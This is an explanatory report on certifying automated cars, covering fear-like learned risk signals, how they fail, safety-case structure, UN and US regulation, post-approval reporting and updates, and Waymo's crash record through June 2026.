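A fear-like signal would arguably give engineers a lasting record of harm, which an ordinary risk estimate lacks. *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) reviews evidence that brains may learn about punishment separately from reward, so that later rewards cannot erase the memory of harm. Suppose a car gains one point for the second it saves each time it tailgates, and loses 5,000 points for a near miss. After 10,000 tailgating trips and one near miss, a model that adds everything together scores tailgating at +5,000, while a separate record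 of harm still contains the near miss.

Biological fear also varies with uncertainty. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes simulations in which a model had to cross a grid with painful squares to reach a reward. A moderate, fixed level of fear reduced the pain but made the journeys longer. When fear started high and fell as the model learned its surroundings, the model was almost as safe and reached the reward sooner. This flexible version could also account for the choices and reaction times of 28 people in a virtual reality task.

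A sceptic could argue that every useful part of a fear-like signal already has a plain engineering name. The fear signal in Hu and colleagues' work is a predicted cost plus an uncertainty score. Engineers can keep harm separate from reward by maximising reward subject to a limit on total harm, which is called a constrained objective. They can also optimise for the average of the worst 5% of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Mahajan and Seymour discuss both methods, and neither requires an emotion. McDuff and Kapoor used data from frightened people, but state that they were not trying to mimic biological processes.

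The sceptics have the better argument about certification, though biology has been a useful source of designs. Calling a signal "fear" does not change its output, and the name can mislead an assessor into expecting the car to keep its distance. Rong and colleagues describe their fear-based car as "somewhat aggressive". At the hardest junction, its median time to collision was 1.1 seconds, compared with 1.6 for the most cautious of the 14 other methods.

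The maker should write the specification in measurable terms, without the word "fear", because a tester cannot check a requirement such as "the car shall be afraid of lorries". The specification could instead require that "the signal shall exceed 0.6 at least four seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle in its lane".

A single number can also hide the reason for an alarm. With β at 0.5, a familiar but dangerous scene (cost 0.9, uncertainty 0.1) and a strange but harmless one (cost 0.1, uncertainty 0.9) both give a fear of 0.5. The car should probably brake for the first and only monitor the second more closely, so the maker should keep the two values separate and record both.

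The uncertainty term needs checking too. Hu and colleagues use an ensemble of networks and average the spread that each network predicts for its own output. This average does not measure how much the networks' predictions differ from one another. Five networks could predict five different outcomes, each with a small spread, and the uncertainty score would still be low.

### Systems that read people's emotions

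A fear-like signal represents conditions on the road, whereas other systems try to detect what a person in the car is feeling. HealthDay's *Passengers brain signals may help self driving cars make safer choices* describes one such system from Tsinghua University in Beijing. It measures passengers' brain activity with infrared light and makes the car drive more cautiously when it detects stress.

Such a system can fail in ways that a road-based signal cannot. A sleeping passenger shows no stress as the car approaches a hidden lorry, a nervous one may show a lot on an empty road, and an empty car has nobody to measure. Measuring passengers also raises privacy questions. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, a definition that does not cover a signal computed from road images.

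McDuff and Kapoor's method needs volunteers' pulse data during training but only a camera afterwards. A manufacturer that used it would have to handle that data properly, but the finished car would not read anyone's emotions. The checks on a fallback user under UN Regulation 157 are for signs that the person is available to drive, not for what the person feels.

### What current guidance leaves out

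The draft aviation standard ED-324 and the rules EASA proposed in November 2025 both leave out reinforcement learning. Neither binds carmakers, but together they show which parts of a fear-like system have an agreed assurance method.

The danger predictor has a better chance of being certified than the driving policy. Lipton and colleagues' fear network is a supervised classifier trained on labelled examples of danger and safety, and McDuff and Kapoor's pulse predictor is also supervised. A maker could freeze either network and test it like any other detector. The driving policies in these studies are trained by reinforcement learning, so they fall outside the more settled guidance even if the fear signal does not.

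Learning after sale is harder to fit into certification. Hu and colleagues designed their method to keep improving the car after its initial training by learning from each takeover. That conflicts with freezing the model before approval, so the maker would have to save the takeover data for central retraining.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI components in road vehicles, but the maker would have to work out for itself how to apply it to a signal that affects several functions at once.

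### A signal used only in training

In the simplest arrangement, the fear signal shapes the reward during training and the maker removes it before the car goes on sale, so the signal needs no ASIL of its own. The trained driving policy must still meet the integrity requirements of whatever it controls. For the motorway car's main hazards, that means ASIL D unless other parts of the car take on some of those requirements.

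The function to specify is therefore the behaviour that training should produce, such as slowing to 80 km/h when the car's view falls to 60 metres. The fear network is a development tool, and the maker should document its data, its settings and the weight λ so that engineers can repeat the training. An assessor will care much more about tests of the finished policy. Comparing that policy with one trained without fear can show whether the signal helped, but the finished car still has to pass, however much the signal helped.

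Lipton and colleagues proved a limited mathematical guarantee. If the best possible policy is in danger at most a fraction ε of the time, training with a perfect fear model lowers average reward by at most λ × ε, when each reward is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005.

The assumption suits video games better than motorway driving. In the proof, a state is dangerous if a catastrophe is only a few moves away. A car at 100 km/h is always a second or two from the crash barrier, so nearly all motorway driving could count as dangerous. If it did, ε would be close to 1 and the possible loss would be half of the maximum reward, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. The guarantee also covers only lost reward, not the number of crashes.

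Independence matters mainly in testing. If the maker uses the same fear network to train the car and to score its tests, neither will account for hazards the network cannot recognise. The test team should score the car on outcomes, such as collisions and distances, using labels from another source.

Hu and colleagues' results are mostly evidence for this use of fear. In their route-driving experiment, they evaluated the car without the expert, and in the Waymo cases they illustrate, the trained car also handled the danger without it. Once the maker has removed the signal, however, it cannot respond to later problems such as a dirty lens, so a car trained this way still needs all the monitors and fallbacks described earlier.

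### A signal that warns a separate controller

The maker could instead leave the signal running and connect it to a separate controller, which decides what to do. This is close to run-time assurance, except that the alarm comes from a learned component. The specification should state the conditions in which the signal works, how early it must rise, how many hazards it may miss and how often it may raise a false alarm. It should also list the responses available to the controller, such as slowing to 80 km/h or doubling the following distance.

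The integrity level a fear signal needs depends on whether the car would be safe without it. Suppose a radar-based controller meets ASIL D and can prevent a collision with a stationary lorry by itself. Under ASIL decomposition, the fear signal could then need only normal quality management, because it adds comfort and time. If the radar sometimes misses the lorry and the safety case relies on the fear signal to catch those misses, the signal takes on part of the safety requirement. It might then need ASIL B, and the maker would need much stronger evidence.

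False alarms can raise the level too, because if the signal can make the controller brake hard, a false alarm can cause dangerous braking in front of a lorry. The controller should therefore limit its response to a fear alarm alone, for example to gentle braking at 2 m/s², and require confirmation from another sensor before responding more strongly.

The controller that takes over must not share the signal's weaknesses. In most of Hu and colleagues' driving experiments, the expert that took over was another learned policy, trained in simulation like the first. This was reasonable for an experiment, but both policies could fail on the same unusual vehicle. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) put a rule-based controller over a learned one. People can understand the rules, so traditional verification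 methods work on them, which makes this design a better model for a car that must be certified.

Safety evidence has to cover the fear-like signal as well as the driving. *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, a study of learned braking in a driving simulator, notes that most studies of risk-aware driving still evaluate a policy by measures such as success rate, reward and fewer collisions. A certifier also needs to know whether the warning arrived in time and whether the signal's values match the actual risk. If the maker presents the signal as a probability, hazards should follow about 20% of readings of 0.2 and 80% of readings of 0.8, in low sun as well as in good light.

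Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their signal may be badly calibrated when perception is severely degraded or a sensor is corrupted, which could cause late or unnecessary takeovers. The motorway car would most need a warning in these anomalous conditions, so its maker cannot replace direct sensor checks with a fear signal.

### A signal that changes the driving directly

A direct signal can lower the speed, redirect the perception system's attention or select a different plan without going through another controller. The maker has to specify what happens at every level of the signal. For example, the car might leave a three-second gap at 0.3 and also stop overtaking at 0.6. The specification also has to cover combinations of signal level and driving situation, such as a high reading halfway through overtaking, when slowing down could leave the car beside a lorry.

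The signal would normally inherit the highest ASIL of any function it can make dangerous. For the motorway car this is probably ASIL D, which is very hard to justify for a learned component. A direct signal also creates a shared cause of failure. If one number controls speed, attention and planning, an error in it can affect all three at once, even if separate teams built them on separate hardware.

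The least obvious danger is that a fear-like signal could misdirect the perception system's attention. If the system examines the part of the scene that triggers the strongest signal in more detail and gives the rest less computing time, a strange advertisement beside the road could draw processing away from a van braking ahead. The manufacturer should guarantee a minimum level of processing for the car's own lane, whatever the signal's value.

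Rong and colleagues' results show why it is important to test each part of such a design separately. At one of their simulated junctions, the complete system succeeded 97.6% of the time and the normal driving policy alone 97.3%, a difference smaller than the variation between training rounds. Adding the emergency policy and the switch therefore did little for the success rate in this test, but it cut the average crossing time from 29.8 to 22.3 seconds.

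The emergency policy does contain something an assessor could check. It calculates how hard the car has to brake for each nearby vehicle:

required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − minimum gap))

If the motorway car approaches a stationary lorry 80 metres away at 27.8 metres per second and must stop 5 metres short, it has to brake at about 5.2 m/s². This figure comes from rearranging the earlier stopping-distance formula, which would work just as well in a conventional emergency braking system. Rong and colleagues also train a network to imitate the safe action without this calculation, but a maker seeking certification should keep the calculation in the car.

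The maker can reduce the burden by designing the car to be acceptably safe with the signal at zero, and allowing the signal only to make it more cautious within fixed limits. For example, the signal could lower the top speed from 100 to 80 km/h, but could never shorten the following distance or stop the car. If the signal is missing, the car still meets its safety goals. The maker must also show that the most cautious setting is safe, since slow cars can be dangerous on a fast motorway.

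### How the signal can fail

| Failure | Used only in training | Warns a separate controller | Changes the driving directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck high | The finished car is too timid | The alarm never stops, and real danger looks the same as normal driving | The car crawls or stops in fast traffic |
| Stuck low | The finished car has learned no extra caution | The controller gets no early warning | The car keeps its normal speed and gap in danger |
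| Late | The car learns caution only when a crash is unavoidable | The controller has to brake harder, or cannot stop in time | The car changes its plan after the safer options have gone |
| Oscillating | Similar situations teach the car different lessons | Control switches back and forth | The car repeatedly slows and speeds up |

Too much fear can make a system less safe. In Mahajan and colleagues' grid, a very high, fixed level of fear slowed the model and exposed it to more pain, because it wandered for so long without reaching its goal. Similarly, a car that crawls along a motorway for an hour because its fear signal is stuck high spends more time exposed to fast traffic.

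The maker needs to analyse these failures under both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, because either a broken chip or glare that hides a lorry can keep the signal low.

A stuck signal is hard to detect because a low, steady reading is normal on an empty road. The car could regularly run a stored image of a stationary lorry through a spare copy of the network and check that the reading rises. This tests the network's software and weights but not the camera, which needs its own checks. A fault in the hardware running the main copy could also go undetected. A time stamp on every reading lets the controller reject old ones.

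Hu and colleagues reduce oscillation by leaving the expert in control for a short time after each takeover. Engineers can also use two thresholds, as at the edge of the ODD, so that caution starts when the signal reaches 0.6 and ends when it falls below 0.4. Either method makes a false alarm last longer. Before approval, the maker should force the signal high, force it low, delay it by a second and switch it rapidly, then measure how the complete car behaves on a bend, in rain and while overtaking.

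### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose the motorway car meets one real hazard every 10,000 kilometres. Its fear signal misses 1% of these hazards and raises one false alarm every 1,000 kilometres. All of these numbers are invented. A fleet that drives 100,000 kilometres a day would meet ten hazards daily. The signal would catch 9.9 of them on average and raise 100 false alarms:

share of alarms that are real = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 100) = 9%

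The fleet would also miss one hazard every ten days. As with the novelty detectors described earlier, most alarms are false because real hazards are so rare.

If the signal acts only in training, none of these alarms occurs on the road. But if it makes errors at this rate on the training data, most of its alarms will penalise the car in harmless situations, and the car may learn to slow down for shadows under bridges. Engineers can correct many of these false alarms because they know how each recorded or simulated scene ended. Missed hazards are harder to correct because no alarm prompts anyone to review them.

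The false alarms are tolerable if a separate controller responds to them mildly. Driving at 80 km/h instead of 100 for ten seconds adds about two seconds to a trip, so 100 false alarms a day would delay the fleet by less than four minutes in total. The missed hazards are tolerable only if the controller can detect them without the signal. Suppose it misses one in 1,000 of them when its failures are independent of the signal's. In the other case below, 5% of the hazards that the signal misses have a cause, such as heavy rain, that also makes the controller miss them. If each car drives 400 hours a year at 100 km/h, the original fleet has about 900 cars.

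| | About 900 cars | A million cars |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 100 a day | 110,000 a day |
| Hazards the signal misses | One every 10 days | 110 a day |
| Hazards both miss, if failures are independent | One every 27 years | One every 9 days |
| Hazards both miss, if 5% share a cause | One every 200 days | Between 5 and 6 a day |

The number in the last row would be very hard to defend, even though not every missed hazard ends in a crash. Halving the signal's misses would halve that number, while removing the shared causes would cut it by about 98%.

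These error rates do the most harm when the signal controls the car directly. If every alarm made the car stop in its lane, 900 cars would make 100 needless stops a day on motorways. If one such stop in 1,000 led to a collision from behind, the signal would cause a crash every ten days, as often as it missed a hazard. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more hazards could make this worse. If that halved the misses but raised the false alarms to 500 a day, the fleet would miss one fewer hazard every 20 days but have a crash from a needless stop every two days.

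With these numbers, the best use of the signal in a running car is to prompt a gentle response from a separate controller that can also find the hazards itself. The maker would still have to prove the 1% figure. By the 3/n rule, that takes about 300 independent hazards with no misses, or 3 million kilometres of driving at one hazard every 10,000 kilometres. Staging hazards on a test track would take far less driving, but the maker would have to show that they are as hard to recognise as real ones.

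## Making the safety case and keeping it true after approval

By now the maker of the motorway car has a hazard list, sensor tests, a stopping manoeuvre, takeover data and evidence about its learned components. The safety case has to link this material, in a form an outsider can check, to the conclusion that the car is acceptably safe on motorways. The maker then has to keep that conclusion true as the software, the roads and the cars change.

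### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car detects a dead front camera within 0.1 seconds". Evidence is a record relevant to the claim, such as test results. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is enough, and it is the easiest part to leave out. If engineers unplugged a camera 3,000 times in a laboratory, they must explain why those clean disconnections resemble the failure of a corroded connector in a six-year-old car.

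No test can settle a claim as broad as "the car is safe on motorways", so the maker divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly.

Counter-evidence is anything that suggests a claim is false, such as four test runs out of 300 in which the car drifted out of its lane. The maker should record counter-evidence beside the claim and explain how it responded. People who want to sell a product tend to look for evidence that supports their claims and stop when they find it, so a file without a single failed test should make an assessor suspicious.

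UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, requires developers to address a long list of topics, including perception, maintenance and misuse, and to justify many of their omissions. The list helps expose missing claims, which can be more dangerous than weak ones and can't be noticed by reading only the claims that are there. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular sensors or tests. It also requires an independent assessment, though the assessor can work for the same company if the role is separate enough from development.

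The standard also requires safety performance indicators, each of which pairs a measurement with a threshold for a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt. A European Commission presentation from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes and injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. Leading indicators matter more for rare anomalies, because years may pass before one causes a crash.

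### A fragment for the lost front camera

Suppose the top claim is that losing the front camera at speeds up to 100 km/h does not create an unreasonable risk of a collision. The car is a Level 3 vehicle that also has radar and lidar. It waits ten seconds for the fallback user to take over, then needs about seven more to stop in its lane. The test numbers and thresholds below are invented.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | The claim has failed if |
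|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The car detects the loss within 0.1 seconds | Software raises an alarm after three missing images | 3,000 disconnections, all detected in time | Fleet records contain a loss that took longer to detect |
| 2. The car can drive without the camera for 17 seconds | Radar and lidar cover the road ahead and the lane | 300 track runs with the camera unplugged, all within the lane | The car leaves its lane after a loss |
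| 3. At most 1% of camera losses also disable the radar | The two have separate power, wiring and processors | Analysis of shared causes | Four or more of 100 camera losses include the radar |
| 4. If the user does not respond, the car stops without a collision | It slows early, switches on its hazard lights and brakes gently | 300 track stops and simulated traffic | More than 1% of stops force a following vehicle to brake hard |

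The threshold for claim 3 is four rather than two because small counts vary by chance. If each camera fails once in 10,000 hours, a fleet of 10,000 cars driving 400 hours a year will have about 100 camera losses every three months. If the true share of double losses is 1%, four or more will occur in only about 2% of quarters. If it is 5%, four or more will occur in about 74% of quarters, so the maker would probably learn within six months that the claim was badly wrong, perhaps before anyone had been injured.

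An assessor would start with the quality of the evidence. The 3,000 disconnections repeat one kind of fault and don't cover the intermittent connector described earlier, which loses two images, delivers one and never triggers the alarm. The maker could count missing images over a whole second instead, and test connectors it has shaken, heated and corroded.

Claim 2 has a similar weakness. The rule for failure-free tests lets 300 successful runs support a failure rate below about 1%, but only for conditions like those on the track. The operational design domain (ODD) includes rain and darkness, and water on the road can hide lane markings from the lidar, so the assessor would ask for the results on a wet bend at night.

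The argument for claim 3 covers electrical causes but leaves out dirt and weather, such as spray from a lorry that affects both sensors. The maker needs records of how both sensors perform in the same spray, because repeating the electrical analysis won't answer this objection.

For claim 4, the assessor might ask who was in the car during the 300 stops. Test drivers know a stop is coming and may take over early, so the stops should include runs in which nobody responds. The simulated drivers behind the car matter just as much, because if they all keep a three-second gap, the simulation leaves out tailgaters, who are the most likely to hit the car.

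Finally, the fragment contains no claim about what happens after the car stops. The fallback user might restart it, find that the camera works again and switch the ADS back on with the connector still loose. A fifth claim could state that the ADS stays off until a workshop has checked the camera. An assessor who evaluated only the four existing claims would miss this gap.

The maker can answer an objection by changing the design, gathering more evidence or narrowing the claim, for instance by lowering the top speed in rain. Raising the threshold after seeing the results would be a poor answer.

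### The competent and careful driver

In July 2026 delegates revised the draft guidance on the UN benchmark of a "competent and careful" human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the benchmark is a general concept under the revised text, and manufacturers should explain how they apply it, allowing for national differences. Manufacturers may compare the car with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or do both, and no approach is presumed to be better.

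The result depends heavily on the reference driver the maker chooses. Suppose the motorway car is doing 100 km/h and a van cuts in 8 metres ahead at 80 km/h. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 6.4 metres to match the van's speed and avoids a collision. A driver who brakes equally hard but reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 10.5 metres and hits the van, so a maker that adopted this slower driver as its reference could call the collision unavoidable.

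Crash statistics are also a difficult benchmark because they include drunk and exhausted drivers. Suppose humans average four crashes per million miles, and half of those crashes happen in the 10% of miles driven by people who are impaired or reckless. The other drivers then have about 2.2 crashes per million miles. An ADS with three would crash 25% less often than the average driver but 35% more often than the careful ones.

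Neither method helps much with the lost camera, because human drivers rarely lose their sight at 100 km/h. The nearest human equivalent may be a windscreen suddenly covered in slush, but few people have measured how well careful drivers cope with that. For failures of this kind, the benchmark gives the maker little to aim for, so the safety case has to rely mostly on its detailed claims.

Consumer advocates and carmakers both say the benchmark is too vague. Consumer Reports (2026), an American nonprofit that tests products, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) agreed that the standard lacks objective measures and added that NHTSA had acknowledged that the necessary data, methods and metrics do not yet exist. For now, the Alliance would rely on the absence of "unreasonable risk".

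The term "unreasonable risk" is more familiar to American lawyers, but it is no easier to measure before a car goes on sale. Consumer Reports explained that US authorities mostly decide what counts as unreasonable risk when they investigate defects and violations of safety standards. A manufacturer that relied on this test alone might learn what level of risk is unacceptable only after an accident.

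### Who checks the argument

A company that chooses its own benchmark, thresholds and tests can write a persuasive safety case for almost any car. Consumer Reports warned that without independent evaluation, safety cases could end up "functioning as unreviewed self-attestations". It asked NHTSA to consider evaluating the cases itself or requiring independent experts to do so. It also wants manufacturers to keep meeting the ordinary federal safety standards, so that they cannot use a claim of good overall safety to excuse failing a brake requirement.

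The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases and urged the United States to vote for the global regulation, but it objects to how much the text prescribes and to who would review the resulting safety cases. Many companies already organise their safety work in other ways, and the Alliance argued that rewriting it as claims, arguments and evidence would cost a lot without necessarily making any car safer. Heavy documentation could also slow improvements to software that changes every few weeks.

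The Alliance also argued that review before sale amounts to type approval, for which NHTSA has neither the legal authority nor the technical staff. It said no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth the text envisages. Germany's approval of a Level 3 motorway system in 2021 partly counters that claim, but the system was limited to 60 km/h, and a driverless car in a city is much harder to assess. If no authority can judge a safety case, there is also reason to doubt a manufacturer's assurance that the case is sound.

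The industry's strongest concern is about lawsuits. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents, and a safety case with all its counter-evidence would help anyone suing the maker. Engineers who expect this may stop writing down their doubts, which are the most useful part of the safety case. The Alliance wants protection against internal safety analyses being used as admissions in court. Complete protection would go too far, because it could leave an injured person unable to prove that the company knew about the fault.

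Independent audits are one answer to the self-attestation problem. Sidley reports that the draft global regulation provides for periodic internal and external audits. According to Inside Global Tech, countries that use the global technical regulation may have a designated assessor, rather than an approval authority, review the safety case. The Alliance would let company employees act as independent reviewers if they are separate enough from the development team. It also asked what qualifications reviewers need, and who is responsible if a reviewer approves a case that later proves wrong.

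An internal reviewer knows the system well and can see confidential data, but depends for promotion on the company whose work is under review. For the motorway car, it would be sensible to have an internal reviewer check every claim and an external reviewer check those that could lead to a death if they were wrong. The external reviewer should choose which raw test records to examine.

Confirmatory tests, in which the assessor checks some of the maker's claims, are the other answer. Twenty tests can reveal a serious weakness but not a rare one:

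| True chance that the car fails each test | Chance that 20 tests reveal it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 18% |

The tests work best when the maker does not know which ones the assessor will choose, because it must then prepare for all of them. The Alliance objected that the scenarios are poorly defined and could duplicate the maker's own work, and suggested auditing the maker's test results instead. An audit is cheaper, but if the maker's test track is always dry, it would not reveal problems that occur only on wet roads. The global regulation leaves confirmatory testing up to each country, so the same car might face 20 tests in one market and none in another.

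Authorities are trying to reduce such differences. A UN workshop on implementing the two texts first met on 15 October 2026 and may continue until November 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It is meant to let authorities, manufacturers and others share interpretations and experience.

The United States is also working on requirements it could enforce directly. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began a rulemaking on ADS performance on 10 March 2026 and expects it to lead to one or more federal safety standards. A "vision test" for automated vehicles, which would measure whether a car can detect people and objects as well as a human can, might be objective enough to become such a standard. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 79% of American adults supported requiring one. The test would not replace a safety case,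 because a car could detect a police roadblock and still drive around it.

### Reporting after approval

An approved safety case is partly a prediction, and in-service monitoring checks whether it was correct. According to Consumer Reports, the UN texts require prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

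Carmakers want narrower definitions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complained that an injury threshold based on "medical attention" could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. It also objected to counting every crash that requires a tow, because a light knock to a sensor can leave an automated car unable to drive. That objection is fair as a point about severity, but the authority should still know if a light knock can disable a car on a motorway.

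It is harder to decide when poor performance without a crash must be reported. In May 2026 SAE proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it posed one within the declared ODD. This would spare authorities many trivial reports, but the maker would normally do the analysis and might not yet have enough data to recognise a rare problem. The maker of the motorway car could avoid some of this difficulty by agreeing its indicator thresholds with the authority before approval and reporting whenever one is crossed.

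According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 to add leading indicators and to use findings from vehicles in service when reviewing approvals. The UN working party on automated vehicles has set up a task force on sharing information about scenarios. If one company's cars misread a type of road closure, other makers could use that information to test their own cars before they encounter one.

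In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving an ADS or Level 2 driver assistance. Before the agency introduced the order in 2021, it learned of many such crashes from the news or the police. A revised version took effect in June 2025. It removed the requirement to report types of crashes that seldom led to further inquiries, along with duplicate reports from several companies about one crash and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report.

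From then until the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 systems. Its follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. The order is still an enforcement tool rather than a permanent regulation. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports for another three years, and it is drafting a rule to make the requirement permanent.

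The two totals do not show which technology is safer, because the data collected under the order do not include how far the vehicles drove. Consumer Reports wants makers to report miles driven with the ADS on. It also wants each crash report to state whether the car had left its ODD, suffered a system failure, asked a human to take over, started a fallback or used remote help. These details would let investigators separate ordinary collisions from failures in anomalous conditions.

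Even a complete crash report would miss most of the events in the camera fragment. If the motorway car loses its camera and stops safely in its lane, the order requires no report because there was no crash. The UN texts come closer to covering these events, but, as SAE pointed out, they do not require a report when the car reaches its end state in an unsafe place. The maker therefore needs its own records of every camera loss, including those that ended safely.

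### Updates and retrained models

Suppose the maker finds in those records that the car brakes late for white lorries in low sun, and retrains the camera network. The new network may fix the problem, but every claim that relied on tests of the old one is now in doubt.

An update can reduce the total number of errors while introducing new ones. For example, engineers might replay 10,000 recorded approaches to stationary vehicles and find that the old network misses 40 and the new one misses 30. The new network could have corrected 35 of the old mistakes and introduced 25 others. If 20 of those 25 involve motorcycles, the update has reduced some hazards but created a new one for motorcyclists. Engineers should therefore compare the totals and also examine every case that got worse.

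Under Regulation 157, a manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to an approved vehicle type. The authority can record a revision if the change is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect, extend the approval after further checks, or require a new approval. The regulation does not define how much retraining falls into each category, and retraining that changes 50 million of a network's parameters might alter its behavior very little or a great deal.

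Regulation 185 also leaves thresholds for system updates open, and the UN group plans to work on them in its coming phase, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Dutch proposal for an AI management system would avoid re-approving each model update, and the Alliance wants to allow small changes to an ODD without full recertification. Both would let makers release improvements quickly. But several small changes can add up to a large one, so the authority should compare each version with the last one it reviewed in full, not only with the previous one.

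Until the UN sets a threshold, the maker can decide from the safety case, by listing the claims that each change affects. The following treatment is a suggestion and not a legal rule:

| Change | Claims it affects | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of the takeover request | Those about handover | Repeat the takeover tests |
| Retrained camera network, same task | All that rely on tests of the camera network | Repeat those tests and notify the authority before release |
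| Camera from a new supplier | Those about faults, perception and shared causes | New hardware and perception tests, probably an extension |
| Snow added to the ODD | Almost all of them | A new assessment |

Investigators also need to know which software a car was running. UN Regulation 156 uses an identification number for software that affects an approval, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a new series of amendments makes the number mandatory for updates after a car is registered. Makers could seek separate approvals for the software in existing cars and in new ones. This would help when new cars have a better camera, because a network trained for the new lens might perform worse with the old one.

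A US maker needs no federal approval for an update, but remains responsible if the update introduces a defect. But vehicles that do not meet every existing safety standard, such as some without manual controls, need an exemption. NHTSA now attaches an operational authorisation to these exemptions and can change its terms as the ADS develops, so a small, slow service could expand in stages. This is close to the principle of a living safety case, although it covers only exempted vehicles.

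Whatever the law requires, the maker should release an update to a few cars first and watch the indicators. If 10,000 cars have 100 camera losses a quarter, a trial on 100 cars would produce only about one in the same period. A small trial can therefore catch a common fault, but the maker still has to run repeated tests of rare events before release.

### Waymo's crash record through June 2026

The largest public record of driverless operation comes from Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

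| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's figures come from the crash reports it files with NHTSA and count crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and estimates of miles driven. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because a busy centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb.

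People do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo also raises the injury rate for human drivers by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where the reductions are at least as large.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, published its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It used federal crash reports for automated vehicles and state databases for human drivers. It found that Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Injury crashes were 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

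The IIHS study covers about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Lewinsky reported in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* that Austin was an exception to the good results. Waymo had probably driven too little there by the end of 2024 for a reliable comparison, and its newer data show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than the human benchmark.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is good independent support for Waymo's analysis, though both studies rely on crash reports that Waymo submitted. It quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as concluding that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The institute also found the federal monitoring system inadequate for a large expansion of driverless vehicles.

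For the motorway car, the most important limit of Waymo's benchmark is that it excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The benchmark is the average human driver, who is easier to outperform than a competent and careful one. A 95% reduction in serious crashes would probably satisfy either standard on city streets, but the result can't be assumed to hold for another road, car or company.

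Averages also hide rare anomalies. Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles, compared with 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate. Suppose some unusual situation arises once every 10 million miles and the car injures someone in half of those cases. This serious flaw would account for only about 14 of the 182 crashes. Removing it would change the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 84%.

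These figures omit failures that don't cause a crash, such as a taxi blocking a junction or entering a closed road. The San Francisco power cut and the freeway closures showed weaknesses of this kind in Waymo's cars.

The types of crash give a better clue to how other drivers respond to the cars. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. The data do not show how many of those 88 followed an unexpected stop. To find out whether stopping in lane is an acceptable response to losing a camera, the maker would have to count the stops and record where each one happened and how hard the traffic behind had to brake.
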